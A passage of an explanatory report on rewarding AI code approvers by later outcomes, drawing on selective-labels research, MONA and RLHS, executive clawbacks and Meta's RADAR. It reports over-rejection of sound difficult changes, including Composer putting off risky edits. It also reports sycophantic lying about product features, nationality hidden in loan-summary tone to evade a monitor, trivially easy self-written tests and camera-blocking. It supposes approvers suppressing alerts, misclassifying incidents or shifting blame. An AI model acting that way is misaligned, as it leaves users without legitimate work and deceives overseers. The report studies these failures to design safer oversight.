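The refund shop finds out how an approved change turned out, but a rejected change never reaches users, so it usually has no later outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this gap in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases the defendant, so nobody can check whether jailed defendants would have returned. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) adds lending and hiring as examples. Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease.

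Scoring only approved changes favours rejection, because a bad approval can lead to an incident or a revert, while a wrongful rejection leaves only a closed pull request that looks like any other. A trained model can learn to avoid risk in the same way, as Composer did when it put off risky edits.

### A hundred changes

Suppose the shop's approver receives 100 changes, of which 75 are sound and simple, 20 are sound but difficult, and 5 are gamed. The shop records a bad outcome for 4% of the simple changes, 15% of the difficult ones, and 60% of the gamed ones. The rate is higher for difficult changes than for simple ones because they touch more code and so are blamed more often for other people's faults. If the approver accepts everything, the shop records three bad outcomes in each group.

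| Approver rejects | Changes approved | Recorded bad outcomes | Rate | Sound changes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 9 | 9% | 0 |
| The 20 difficult changes | 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 20 |
| The 5 gamed changes | 95 | 6 | 6.3% | 0 |
| Both groups | 75 | 3 | 4% | 20 |

An approver that catches all the gaming can cut its rate from 6.3% to 4% by also rejecting the 20 difficult changes. An approver that can't recognise any gaming can still cut its rate from 9% to 7.5% by rejecting anything long or complicated.

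The incentive to reject difficult changes depends on how much a good approval earns. If the shop looks only at the rate of bad outcomes, the approver loses nothing by rejecting them. If a good approval earns 1, blame costs 5, and a sound but difficult change has a 15% chance of being wrongly blamed, then approving a difficult change that is certain to be sound is still worth 1 − 5 × 0.15 = 0.25. But false blame lowers the level of risk above which the approver does better to reject, here to an 11% chance that the change is bad.

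Evidence from lending fits this. Cole and colleagues' strong contract also rewarded good loans, and it hardly reduced approvals of them. *Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009) studied officers at India's government-owned banks, who had much less to gain from lending. Their pay rose mainly with seniority. They got no explicit reward for a good loan and no penalty for caution, but a default could lead to a corruption investigation.

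The researchers used quarterly records from about 43,000 branches to compare branches where a fraud had been discovered with other branches. In the quarter after the discovery, loan growth at the affected branches fell to roughly zero. After two years, they were lending about 20% less than they otherwise would have. Most of the decline was in high-quality loans, and other branches of the same bank in the same town also cut back. Yet investigations were rare, with only 1.2% of branches reporting a suspected fraud in 15 years. Some of the decline may have been healthy, because an investigation can also end loans that should not have continued. Banerjee and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the lasting part of the decline was good or bad.

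### Rejections as labels

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shop couldn't reliably fill the gap by counting every rejected change as a bad one. The researchers collected closed pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects and dropped those without human comments. That left 9,799, of which 3,620 had been rejected. Two people then classified each of 717 pull requests by hand, including 353 of the rejected ones.

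Only 126 of the 353 rejections (35.7%) reflected a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 110 (31.2%) had to do with workflow. For example, another change had already solved the problem, or the pull request was only a trial run. The other 117 (33.1%) had no visible reason. So agent failure caused somewhere between 36% and 69% of the rejections, depending on what lay behind the unexplained ones. An approver trained to treat every rejected change as bad would learn from labels that were unjustified in at least 31% of cases. (A workflow reason doesn't show that the code was sound, either, since a duplicate can also be faulty.)

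The share of rejections that were clear failures also differed between agents, at 48% for OpenAI Codex's pull requests and 24% for Devin's, so a model trained on raw rejections might learn to rate an agent lower because of the projects it works in. Approvals are imperfect labels too. In 15.4% of the merged pull requests, the agent had revised its work after feedback or a reviewer had added fixes, so a good later outcome was partly due to the reviewer.

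Other studies, with different samples and categories, also found that many rejections had little to do with the code. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 22% of 600 rejected pull requests had problems in the code, and the largest group never got meaningful attention from a human reviewer. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 326 proposed fixes and found only 16 that maintainers had turned down after review and revision. For security-related changes, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 38.8% of rejections had no explanation. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), some rejected fixes were never finished, for example because the agent hit its provider's usage limit. A team that wants to learn from its rejections should at least have approvers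 record a reason for each one, and keep "faulty" separate from "no longer needed".

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tests the shortcut of treating every rejected loan applicant as a defaulter. It uses data from a lender that had approved some loans at random, so credit models could be tested on applicants the lender would normally have refused. It scores the models by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of good and bad borrowers. A model trained with the shortcut scored 0.67, the worst of the ten methods tested. Ignoring the rejected applicants gave 0.80, and the paper's own method, which infers labels for only some of them, gave 0.82.

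Ignoring rejections causes much more error when measuring a model than when training it. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the estimate based on accepted applicants was that 1.4% of the loans a model approved would go bad, but the true figure for new applicants was 21%. The error shrinks as a lender accepts more applicants, so it is probably smaller for a team that approves most changes.

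### Judging the decision instead of the result

Instead of relying on outcomes, the shop could judge how the approver decided, based on what it read, what it ran and what reasons it gave. Psychologists call this process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, which judges people only on results. Process accountability covers rejections as easily as approvals, because the approver can leave a record of its work either way.

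It may also protect approvers from outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker knew. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a 1988 experiment, this time with 692 people. All of them read about a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision to operate 1.81 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and 0.45 when told that it had failed. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed the bias.

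When a shop reopens a case after a bad outcome to ask what the approver could have seen, knowing how the case ended can bias the reviewer. The shop could hide the outcome from the reviewer and mix in approvals that turned out well.

Early laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which process accountability made people search more thoroughly for information and less likely to keep investing in a failing project. In most of these experiments, though, participants didn't know what their evaluators thought a good process was, so they had to find reasons that would satisfy anyone. Employees usually do know, and according to the review, they may follow the accepted procedure even when it is defective. Philip Tetlock, a co-author, said in an interview with Government Executive (2017)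 that accountability helps when people answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know.

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) tested for conformity by having people learn to make predictions from several uncertain clues. People accountable for their process tended to follow the rules too closely, while those accountable for outcomes tended to stray too far from them. A code approver that follows a known checklist too closely might reject a sound change because its description is incomplete, or approve a gamed one because the tests pass and the formatting is correct.

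In *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant overall difference between outcome and process accountability. Participants performed better under process accountability on the three simpler tasks, by 0.96 standard deviations, and better under outcome accountability on the six complex ones, by 0.48. Results varied so much within both groups of tasks that this pattern is only suggestive.

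*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, an earlier paper by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), offers a possible explanation. Process accountability improved judgments when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Code review is mostly the second kind of task, because a line that is harmless on its own can cause a fault when combined with code in another file.

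That may give only limited support to outcome accountability for approvers, because one of the complex tasks in the meta-analysis was a forecasting tournament, where every question got an answer whatever the forecaster had predicted. An approver doesn't learn how the changes it rejects would have turned out. It seems sensible to judge approvals partly on their outcomes, and rejections on their reasons unless the shop can obtain an outcome for them too.

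### Testing the rejected changes

The cheapest way to get an outcome for a rejected change is to run the held-out tests on it anyway. Suppose the approver in the example rejects the 20 difficult changes and the 5 gamed ones. If the tests catch 90% of gamed changes and wrongly fail 5% of sound ones, 19 or 20 of the 25 will pass, and nearly all of those will be sound. The shop could learn the same day that the approver was too cautious. It has to pay for computing time and writing the tests, and reporting the results gradually reveals what the tests contain.

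However, passing the tests doesn't prove that a change was wrongly rejected, since METR's maintainers had good reasons to turn down many changes that had passed. If the shop penalised its approver for every rejected change that passed, it would be rewarding the pass rate again, so it would do better to have a second person read those changes. The tests also can't settle disputes about what the specification leaves out, or reveal faults that appear only under real traffic.

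### Letting rejected changes run

To get production evidence, the shop has to let some rejected changes run. A trial deployment might send 1% of refunds through the rejected code. If the shop handles 10,000 refunds a week, that is 100 a week, and a fault that affects one refund in 200 has only a 39% chance of showing up in the first week. The shop also has to run two versions at once and compensate any customers who get the wrong amount. For a simple calculation, it can avoid harming customers by running the rejected code on copies of real refunds and comparing the amounts.

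Some changes, such as a new format for the whole customer database, don't suit a trial because the shop can't confine them to a few users or easily undo them. A short trial is also unlikely to expose a security hole or show that the code will be hard to maintain.

Releasing a random sample of rejected changes gives less biased evidence about ordinary use. The shop could randomly release one in ten of the rejected changes it considers low-risk, follow them for the full outcome window, and count each one ten times to estimate how all the low-risk rejections would have turned out. The approver shouldn't know in advance which ones the shop will release, or take the blame if one fails.

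Releasing a sample of rejected changes takes time, and any bad changes in the sample can do damage. If the approver rejects 25 of every 100 changes and half of those are low-risk, a shop that makes 20 decisions per working day needs about a year to release 60 low-risk rejected changes. That is enough to estimate a bad-outcome rate of around 20% to within ten percentage points.

The sample would leave out rejected changes to payment code or security settings, which may include many of the difficult changes. Giving extra weight to the changes it includes can't make up for this. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that reweighted loan data still lack the kinds of applicant found only among the rejected.

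If a shop assigns changes to its approvers at random, it can compare their results to see whether one rejects too much, without overruling any of them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds on the fact that a case one person rejects might have gone to someone who would have accepted it. In the example, an approver who rejects only the gamed changes approves 95 in 100, with 6 bad outcomes. One who also rejects the difficult changes approves 75, with 3 bad outcomes. The 20 extra approvals led to only 3 more bad outcomes, which suggests that the stricter approver is too strict.

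This comparison relies on the lenient approver accepting everything the strict one does, and ruling out luck takes far more than 100 changes per approver. The shop also learns nothing about changes that all of its approvers would reject.

### Paying for correct rejections

A flat reward for every rejection would make the problem worse. With a reward of 0.5 per rejection, the approver would reject a difficult change that was certain to be sound, because approving it earns only 0.25. The reward has to depend on evidence that the rejection was right.

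That evidence could be a failing input, as with the code judge in *Beyond the Verdict*. The shop's approver would earn its 0.5 by supplying a refund amount that the new code gets wrong. The shop can quickly check the code's result for that amount against a trusted solution. Finding such an amount takes longer than simply rejecting the change, so the reward has to be large enough to justify the extra work.

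Some good reasons for rejecting a change can't be shown with a failing input. The code may be impossible to maintain, or contain a timing fault that appears once in a thousand runs. The shop could reward these rejections if a second reviewer agrees, but that requires another review, and two reviewers with the same habits may make the same mistake. Rewarding rejections that come with a failing input also does little to deter wrongful ones. An approver that rejects a sound but difficult change without such an input gives up only the 0.25 it would have gained by approving it, so the shop still needs tests or a random sample to find out how often that happens.

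## Can the approver learn to game the later outcome too?

So far the shop's outcome records have been slow, incomplete and noisy, but nobody has distorted them on purpose. An approver whose reward depends on those records gains when fewer failures are recorded, even if the code fails just as often. Two papers from January 2025 disagree about whether judging an AI by the consequences of its actions makes gaming more or less likely.

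### The case for hindsight

Many AI models learn from people's ratings of their answers. Someone who rates advice before acting on it has to predict how things will turn out, and the model can influence that prediction by sounding optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating in hindsight. A second model simulates what happens when the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator rates the advice after seeing the simulated result.

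Their main experiment simulated a marketplace. A chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer, played by a language model, had to ask about them. The researchers scored each customer's true utility as −1 for buying a product that lacked a required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. The table gives the results for a small model, Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method.

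| Feedback used in training | Average satisfaction rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to get nearly perfect scores while leaving customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed two of the products had it when none did. The version trained on hindsight told the customer the truth.

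Liang and colleagues also had 200 people shop with the help of another small model, trained in one of the two ways. Before learning how their purchases had turned out, people rated the two versions almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Afterwards, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

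The last row of the table shows that the simulation doesn't have to be very good. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors give the chatbot no reason to mislead anyone, as long as nothing the chatbot says can affect those errors, just as a salesman's claims can't change a television's resolution.

Researchers have since used hindsight to judge agents that act in many steps. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rescores each recorded action in light of its immediate result. But a judge that sees only a little of what happens next can do worse than one that sees none of it. In an example from *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold first. When the judge saw only each action's immediate result, its score for this mistake rose to 0.90, and its score for opening the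 microwave fell to 0.18. The microwave score recovered to 0.66 once the judge saw the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 with the full record. A short outcome window could mislead the refund shop in the same way, for example if a change stops an error message without correcting the refund.

### The case for foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue that approval should rest on what an overseer expects an action to lead to, and that the overseer shouldn't look at what it actually led to. They worry about multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one action to set up a reward that it collects with a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it trains an agent to choose actions that maximise

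immediate reward + expected sum of all later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent to maximise

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval is a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model or a whole research team. The agent still learns to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. A plan whose benefits the overseer can't see earns nothing extra.

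In the test-driven development experiment, a model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) first turned a programming problem into test cases and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for code that passed. Nobody rewarded it for tests that covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as a set that all expected the same answer. (For the refund function, every test might refund an item that cost nothing, so code that always returned zero would pass.)

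MONA used the same two rewards, but the reward for passing code no longer counted towards the choice of tests. The model's measured reward was lower than under ordinary training, but its code did better on good held-out tests. MONA prevented the easy tests without having to detect them. However, it doesn't protect against gaming within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the model could still have hard-coded the expected answers when writing the code.

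### Reward hacking returned when approval used outcomes

A second experiment is the most relevant to later outcomes. A model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers used synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

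With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with concern, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the overseer judged the summary without using the final decision, and the model didn't learn to do this.

Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on outcomes. They passed each summary to a frozen model, which decided on the loan, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model in training still optimised one step at a time and could not coordinate with a later step of its own. It learned to signal nationality through tone anyway, because the frozen model responded to the signal. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions changed.

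The two papers' results are compatible because their outcome measures differed. In the marketplace, the outcome measured what the customer wanted, and the chatbot couldn't alter it after the sale. In the loan task, the outcome score rewarded something the designers had forbidden, and the summary could influence the score. Judging in hindsight keeps a model from gaining by raising an evaluator's expectations, but it also rewards the model for exploiting any flaw in the outcome measure.

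They also have different systems in mind. Farquhar and colleagues describe hindsight feedback as a remedy for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), which takes only one step. They expect foresight to be safer for future AI much more capable than people, but think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, where they would first increase monitoring. Another drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn a good strategy if its overseer fails to recognise it.

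It is still unclear how well foresight works with a realistic overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used a toy task from the original MONA paper, in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with another box. In the original data, an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera 91.5% of the time, and one trained with MONA and perfect forecasts never did. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with ones learned from examples. The best resulting agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect forecasts. Heath's training runs had at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so this agent may not have learned enough to do the intended task or to block the camera.

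### From the proposer's reward to the approver's

MONA trains the proposer on an overseer's approval. The overseer gets no reward for approving, so the experiments don't show what an overseer would do if its own reward depended on outcomes.

The argument applies to the shop's approver if we treat the verdict as the action and the production record as the reward. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. The safest relies on the overseer's prediction of how it would finish the task itself. The least safe lets events play out in the real environment and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. An approver trained on production failures is at the least safe end.

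The argument also holds only if the approver can influence the recorded outcome in some way other than choosing good changes. That depends on the approver's job.

An approver that only answers "approve" or "reject", and never deals with the change again, has very little influence over the later outcome. It can't alter the shop's record of faults, but it can still learn to favour changes whose faults the shop doesn't record. MONA wouldn't prevent this, because the approver does it in one step.

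An approver that also writes review comments has more ways to game the later outcome. For example, it could ask the proposer to catch every error in the refund code and return a default amount. This can look like careful engineering, but it replaces crashes that would have been logged with wrong refunds that nobody notices.

The risk is greatest if the model that approves changes also sorts the later incident reports. If the shop trains it on the whole sequence, attributing an incident to another cause raises its reward for the earlier approval. Scoring the two jobs separately removes that reward for misreporting. But in the loan experiment, the model in training learned to influence the result through a frozen model that wasn't rewarded for it. An approver could likewise learn to add a note such as "depends on the payment provider's data format", which the incident sorter later treats as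 evidence of an outside cause. The loan result makes this plausible, but the experiment didn't test an AI approver.

Employees can work out how to game the later outcome without being trained to, because they remember what they approved, know when the outcome window closes and often help investigate failures.

### What an approver could change after approving

The table lists some ways to improve the record of an approval without improving the change.

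| What the approver influences | Example in the refund shop | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Makes an alert for mismatched refunds less sensitive | Nobody records the fault |
| Classification | Labels a complaint "expected behaviour" | The fault doesn't count as a failure |
| Blame | Points to another change in the same release | Another approver takes the penalty |
| Timing | Keeps the new code off for most customers until the window closes | The fault appears too late to count |
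| Repair | Asks for a quick fix and describes it as an improvement | The fault disappears without a bad mark |

Several of these are often good practice. Releasing code to a few customers first limits the damage if it is faulty, and the shop wants approvers to get faults fixed quickly. So the shop can't just forbid these practices, and it may be hard to tell whether an approver is using them to protect customers or a bonus.

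An approver who can influence whether failures are detected can lose the incentive to reject gamed changes. In the shop's starting case, approving a change that is certainly gamed brings a reward of 1 and an expected penalty of 3. If the approver can cut the detection rate from 60% to 10%, the expected penalty falls to 0.5, and the approver does better by approving the change and hiding the failure.

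Honest approvers have a reason to interfere too. At a false-blame rate of 5%, each approval of a sound change brings an average of 0.25 in undeserved penalties, which an approver can avoid by getting the false marks removed. Doubling the penalty doubles this gain. A harsher scheme may therefore lead careful people to spend more time disputing the records, and the habits and permissions they acquire to remove undeserved marks would also help them remove deserved ones.

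### Executives and the limits of the trigger

Company clawbacks show how people can avoid a penalty that depends on one kind of bad outcome. Executives have to repay bonuses if the company later restates (corrects and reissues) its accounts. This trigger covers accounting errors, but executives can also raise reported profits without breaking accounting rules.

*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared 236 US companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks with 236 similar companies that hadn't. After adoption, companies managed their profits less through accruals, which are accounting estimates such as how many customers won't pay their bills. They managed profits more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending to improve this year's result. Total earnings management didn't fall, and by the paper's measure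 it rose slightly.

The shift came mainly from fast-growing companies and those with many short-term investors, where executives were under the most pressure to meet profit targets. Companies that made more of these real cuts had higher profits and share returns at first, but the gains disappeared after three years. Because companies chose whether to adopt clawbacks, other differences between adopters and non-adopters may explain part of the result. Still, one would expect this pattern if clawbacks made one method of meeting targets riskier but left the pressure to meet them unchanged.

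Other studies found further substitutes. In one, reported by CFO Dive, executives subject to clawbacks met profit expectations by lowering their companies' tax rates. A dissertation, *The Effect of Clawback on Managerial Use of Expectations Management*, found that companies with clawbacks were more likely to issue forecasts that led analysts to lower their targets. Similarly, an approver of software changes who is penalised only for reverts might push developers to patch faulty code instead of reverting it.

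### Restatements under the US rule

Executives may also be able to keep an error from triggering a clawback. A US company that finds a material error in its past accounts has to issue a formal ("Big R") restatement. It can correct a smaller error less conspicuously, through a revision ("little r" restatement). Managers have some discretion over which errors are material. Thompson (2023), in *Reporting misstatements as revisions*, judged 29% of revisions suspect based on regulatory guidance and common benchmarks. An earlier draft of the study found that companies with clawbacks were more likely to choose a revision when the error left room for judgment.

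In October 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted a rule requiring listed companies to recover bonuses after either kind of restatement. Thompson told NDSU, Thompson's university, that the findings were probably one reason the rule included revisions. Commissioner Peirce (2022) objected that the SEC had not substantiated its concern that companies chose between the two kinds opportunistically. Even this wider trigger doesn't cover "out-of-period adjustments", according to Akin Gump's *SEC Adopts Final Clawback Rules*. In these, a company corrects an error from earlier accounts in its current ones because the error is immaterial to both.

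Ervine (2026), in *Clawbacks*, reports counts by the analyst Olga Usvyatsky of what companies have disclosed under the rule.

| Companies disclosing | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of an error | 206 | 169 | 142 |
| Analysis of whether to recover pay | 29 | 70 | 57 |
| Recovery of pay | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Disclosed corrections fell by 31% in two years. This could mean companies make fewer errors or classify more of them differently. Usvyatsky thinks repeated audits probably affected the 2024 figures too. The SEC sanctioned an audit firm, BF Borgers, in May 2024, and new auditors found errors when they rechecked its clients' accounts, though companies disclosed most of these in the last quarter of the year. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) considers the repeated audits unlikely to explain the whole decline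 in 2025. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2025) suggests that companies may be moving borderline errors into out-of-period adjustments. The counts can't settle the question because companies don't have to flag those adjustments.

Some evidence suggests that the SEC's clawback rule has improved accounting. University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a study of US companies from 2019 to 2024. Companies that had no clawback policy before the rule hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. They didn't raise chief executives' pay or make it depend less on performance. The researchers say it is too early to judge the effect on misreporting, since errors often take years to surface.

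Even when companies disclose an error, they rarely recover any pay. In 2025, 235 companies flagged a correction and eight recovered pay. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (2025) describes a sample of about 30 companies' explanations from 2024, in which 53% said that the error hadn't affected the measures used to set bonuses. Outsiders may soon find it harder to track corrections and recoveries. In November 2026, the SEC proposed removing the disclosure checkboxes from annual reports while keeping the duty to recover pay, according to Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026).

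The evidence from executives gives good reason to expect people to shift towards whatever the trigger leaves out. It gives less reason to expect them to corrupt the record, because the recent fall in corrections has several innocent explanations. Executives also run the companies whose accounts they report, whereas a shop can choose how much control its approvers have over the incident log.

### Keeping the outcome out of the approver's reach

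The simplest protection is to have somebody else measure the outcome. The shop can define a bad outcome before the approval and give the job of classifying incidents to people whose pay doesn't depend on the answer. It can also stop the approver from changing alerts or the release schedule during the window. The loan experiment suggests that investigators should also form a view of the cause before they read the approver's notes. Held-out tests, provided they don't leak, are easier to protect than production records because the approver has no role after giving its verdict.

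Measuring several outcomes makes interference harder. Suppose the shop keeps three separate records, such as incident reports, customer complaints and a nightly comparison of refunds with the bank's figures. Each shows a failure for 60% of gamed changes and, wrongly, for 5% of sound ones. If the three are independent and the shop penalises an approval when at least two show a failure, it penalises approvals of 65% of gamed changes and only 0.7% of sound ones. Suppressing a single record would remove the penalty if it were the only one, but an approver that suppresses one of three still faces a 36% chance of a penalty for a gamed change. That is an expected loss of 1.8, so the approver does better to reject the change.

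Real records are less independent than this, since a complaint often leads to an incident report. At least one of them should be hard for the approver to affect, like the bank's figures. *Clawbacks and Earnings Management*, a theoretical study, similarly distinguishes accounting results, which a manager can distort, from later cash flows, which nobody can distort in the model. It finds that a stronger clawback on the accounting results can cause substitution, or even manipulation where a weak clawback would have caused none.

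The shop can check a random sample of older approvals to catch faults that appear just after the window closes. The approver then can't count on being safe after any particular date, though the shop has to accept that some penalties will come very late.

The most cautious option is to keep production outcomes for auditing and leave them out of the approver's reward. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, since what survives is whatever the monitor can't detect. Under their approach, the shop would train its approver on the judgments of careful reviewers who don't know how the change turned out, and use the production record to find where those reviewers go wrong. If split refunds keep failing, the shop can teach the reviewers to check them, and the approver would then learn from reviewers who understand the problem.

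Leaving later outcomes out of training gives up much of what made them attractive. The approver learns nothing from a failure until a person has noticed the pattern, and it inherits any blind spots the reviewers have. If the shop keeps retraining its approver until the audit looks good, the audit also becomes a training signal, although choosing among a few versions puts much less optimization pressure on the measure than thousands of individual rewards would. The shop's current approver only gives verdicts, so protected records and several outcome measures are probably enough for it. The case for leaving outcomes out of training becomes much stronger once the approver can also write to the logs, direct the proposer or investigate its own failures.

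## How do working approval systems use later outcomes?

Companies that let AI approve software changes track what happens afterwards, but mostly use the results to decide which changes the AI may approve. No company seems to have published an account of paying an approver according to later outcomes or taking a reward back. The most detailed description of a working system is Adams and colleagues' paper on Meta's automatic approval system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

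### How RADAR approves a change

RADAR first checks where a change came from, because its requirements depend on the source. It sends some changes to human reviewers regardless of source, including any that touch code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. The refund fix might well be one of these changes.

RADAR then checks the change's Diff Risk Score, which ranks changes by how likely they are to cause a production incident. With a limit of 20%, only changes in the safest fifth can continue. The table shows typical settings.

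| Source of the change | Needs a clean 60-day record | Must be among the safest | AI model reads each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script making a mechanical edit | No | No limit | No |
| Script that uses AI | No | 20% | Yes |
| Runbook with a strong safety record | Yes | 50% | Yes |
| Other runbooks | Yes | 20% | Yes |
| Person | No | 5% | Yes |

Each part of Meta can choose its own score limits, and one has relaxed its limit for automated changes so far that the score effectively no longer filters them.

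Next, a language model reads the code. It must assign every part of the change to a safe category, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change with any sign of risk, such as a logic error or a security hole, goes to a person.

If an automated change also passes fixed validation checks, it waits for a set time before merging, and a person can reject it during the wait. Developers whose own changes pass can merge them at once and have a person review them afterwards. RADAR waives that later review if the change meets a stricter standard.

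### A risk score trained on incidents

RADAR's risk score is the part of the system based most directly on production outcomes. Meta trains it on past changes, including those that caused severe faults. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) compares an early statistical version with language models trained for the same job. When Meta held back the riskiest 10% of changes, the statistical version caught 27.9% of all changes that caused severe faults, and the language models caught about 42%.

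*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version based on the open model Llama 3. The prompt asks whether a change could cause an outage, and the model can answer only 0 or 1. The score depends on how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

About two in every thousand changes cause an outage. A score that catches 40% of these by flagging the riskiest tenth of all changes therefore flags more than 120 harmless changes for each harmful one. That is acceptable if a flag only prompts a person to look more closely, but a flag would be a very poor basis for a penalty.

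Other organisations train similar models. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes one at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of changes had caused incidents. The paper reports that the model caught 79% of the risky changes in held-out data from 2024, and that 93% of its warnings were correct. Prime Video probably counts much smaller problems as incidents than Meta does, so the two companies' results aren't comparable.

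Such a score can also mildly penalise a team for past failures. In the regulated IT organisation that *Learning from Change* (2026) studied, longer past outages raised the predicted risk of a team's next changes. If high scores lead to extra checks, that team's approvals become slower. A model is also harder to game than the questionnaires that many companies use, in which the person requesting a change rates its risk. According to *SENTRY* (2026), these questionnaires reward people who know how to get a low score, and many major incidents come from changes rated low-risk.

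### What RADAR's results can and can't show

Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes one third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. If other changes cause incidents at the rate Liu and colleagues give for outages, the 331,720 changes that RADAR put into the codebase would have caused about 13 incidents. Experts at Meta reviewed every incident and seem, from a terse footnote, to have concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

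RADAR selects low-risk changes and leaves the rest to people, so these comparisons don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In the 2024 figures, the half of changes that a language model ranked as riskier accounted for about 89% of severe faults. An approver that accepted the entire safer half without reading it would therefore have a fault rate about one eighth that of the other half. RADAR's rules about the source and type of change should widen the difference. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much the AI reviewer adds.

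Adams and colleagues say their figures are not causal estimates. They calculate the rates over all the changes RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR did not itself put into the codebase. Any of those that never went live could not have failed, so counting them would make RADAR's record look better.

The evidence on loosening the limits is even weaker. Meta raised one limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60%. The paper concludes that safety didn't suffer, but its revert and incident rates cover all reviewed changes together, so they can't show whether the wider limit let in more bad ones. Meta could measure RADAR's effect directly by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers instead of RADAR.

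### Who loses permission

When an approved change causes an incident, the main consequence is that the runbook that made the change loses automatic approval, which requires a clean record. Other runbooks that make the same kind of edit can keep automatic approval if their own records are clean. People who rely on the first runbook have to wait for human reviewers again, which gives them a reason to improve it.

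Requiring zero incidents is a much harder test for runbooks that make many changes than for those that make few. A runbook that caused incidents in two of every thousand changes would have an 82% chance of making 100 changes without an incident. At the highest daily limit of 2,000 changes, it would have a 2% chance of going one day without an incident. To have a 90% chance of going 60 days without one at that pace, a runbook would need to cause less than one incident per million changes.

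The paper describes no reward for the reviewing model and no penalty when it approves a bad change. If the model overlooked the same kind of fault in changes from ten runbooks, Meta could block all ten runbooks while the model kept overlooking it in changes from others. Meta's engineers can adjust the limits or pause automatic approval, but they have to notice the pattern first.

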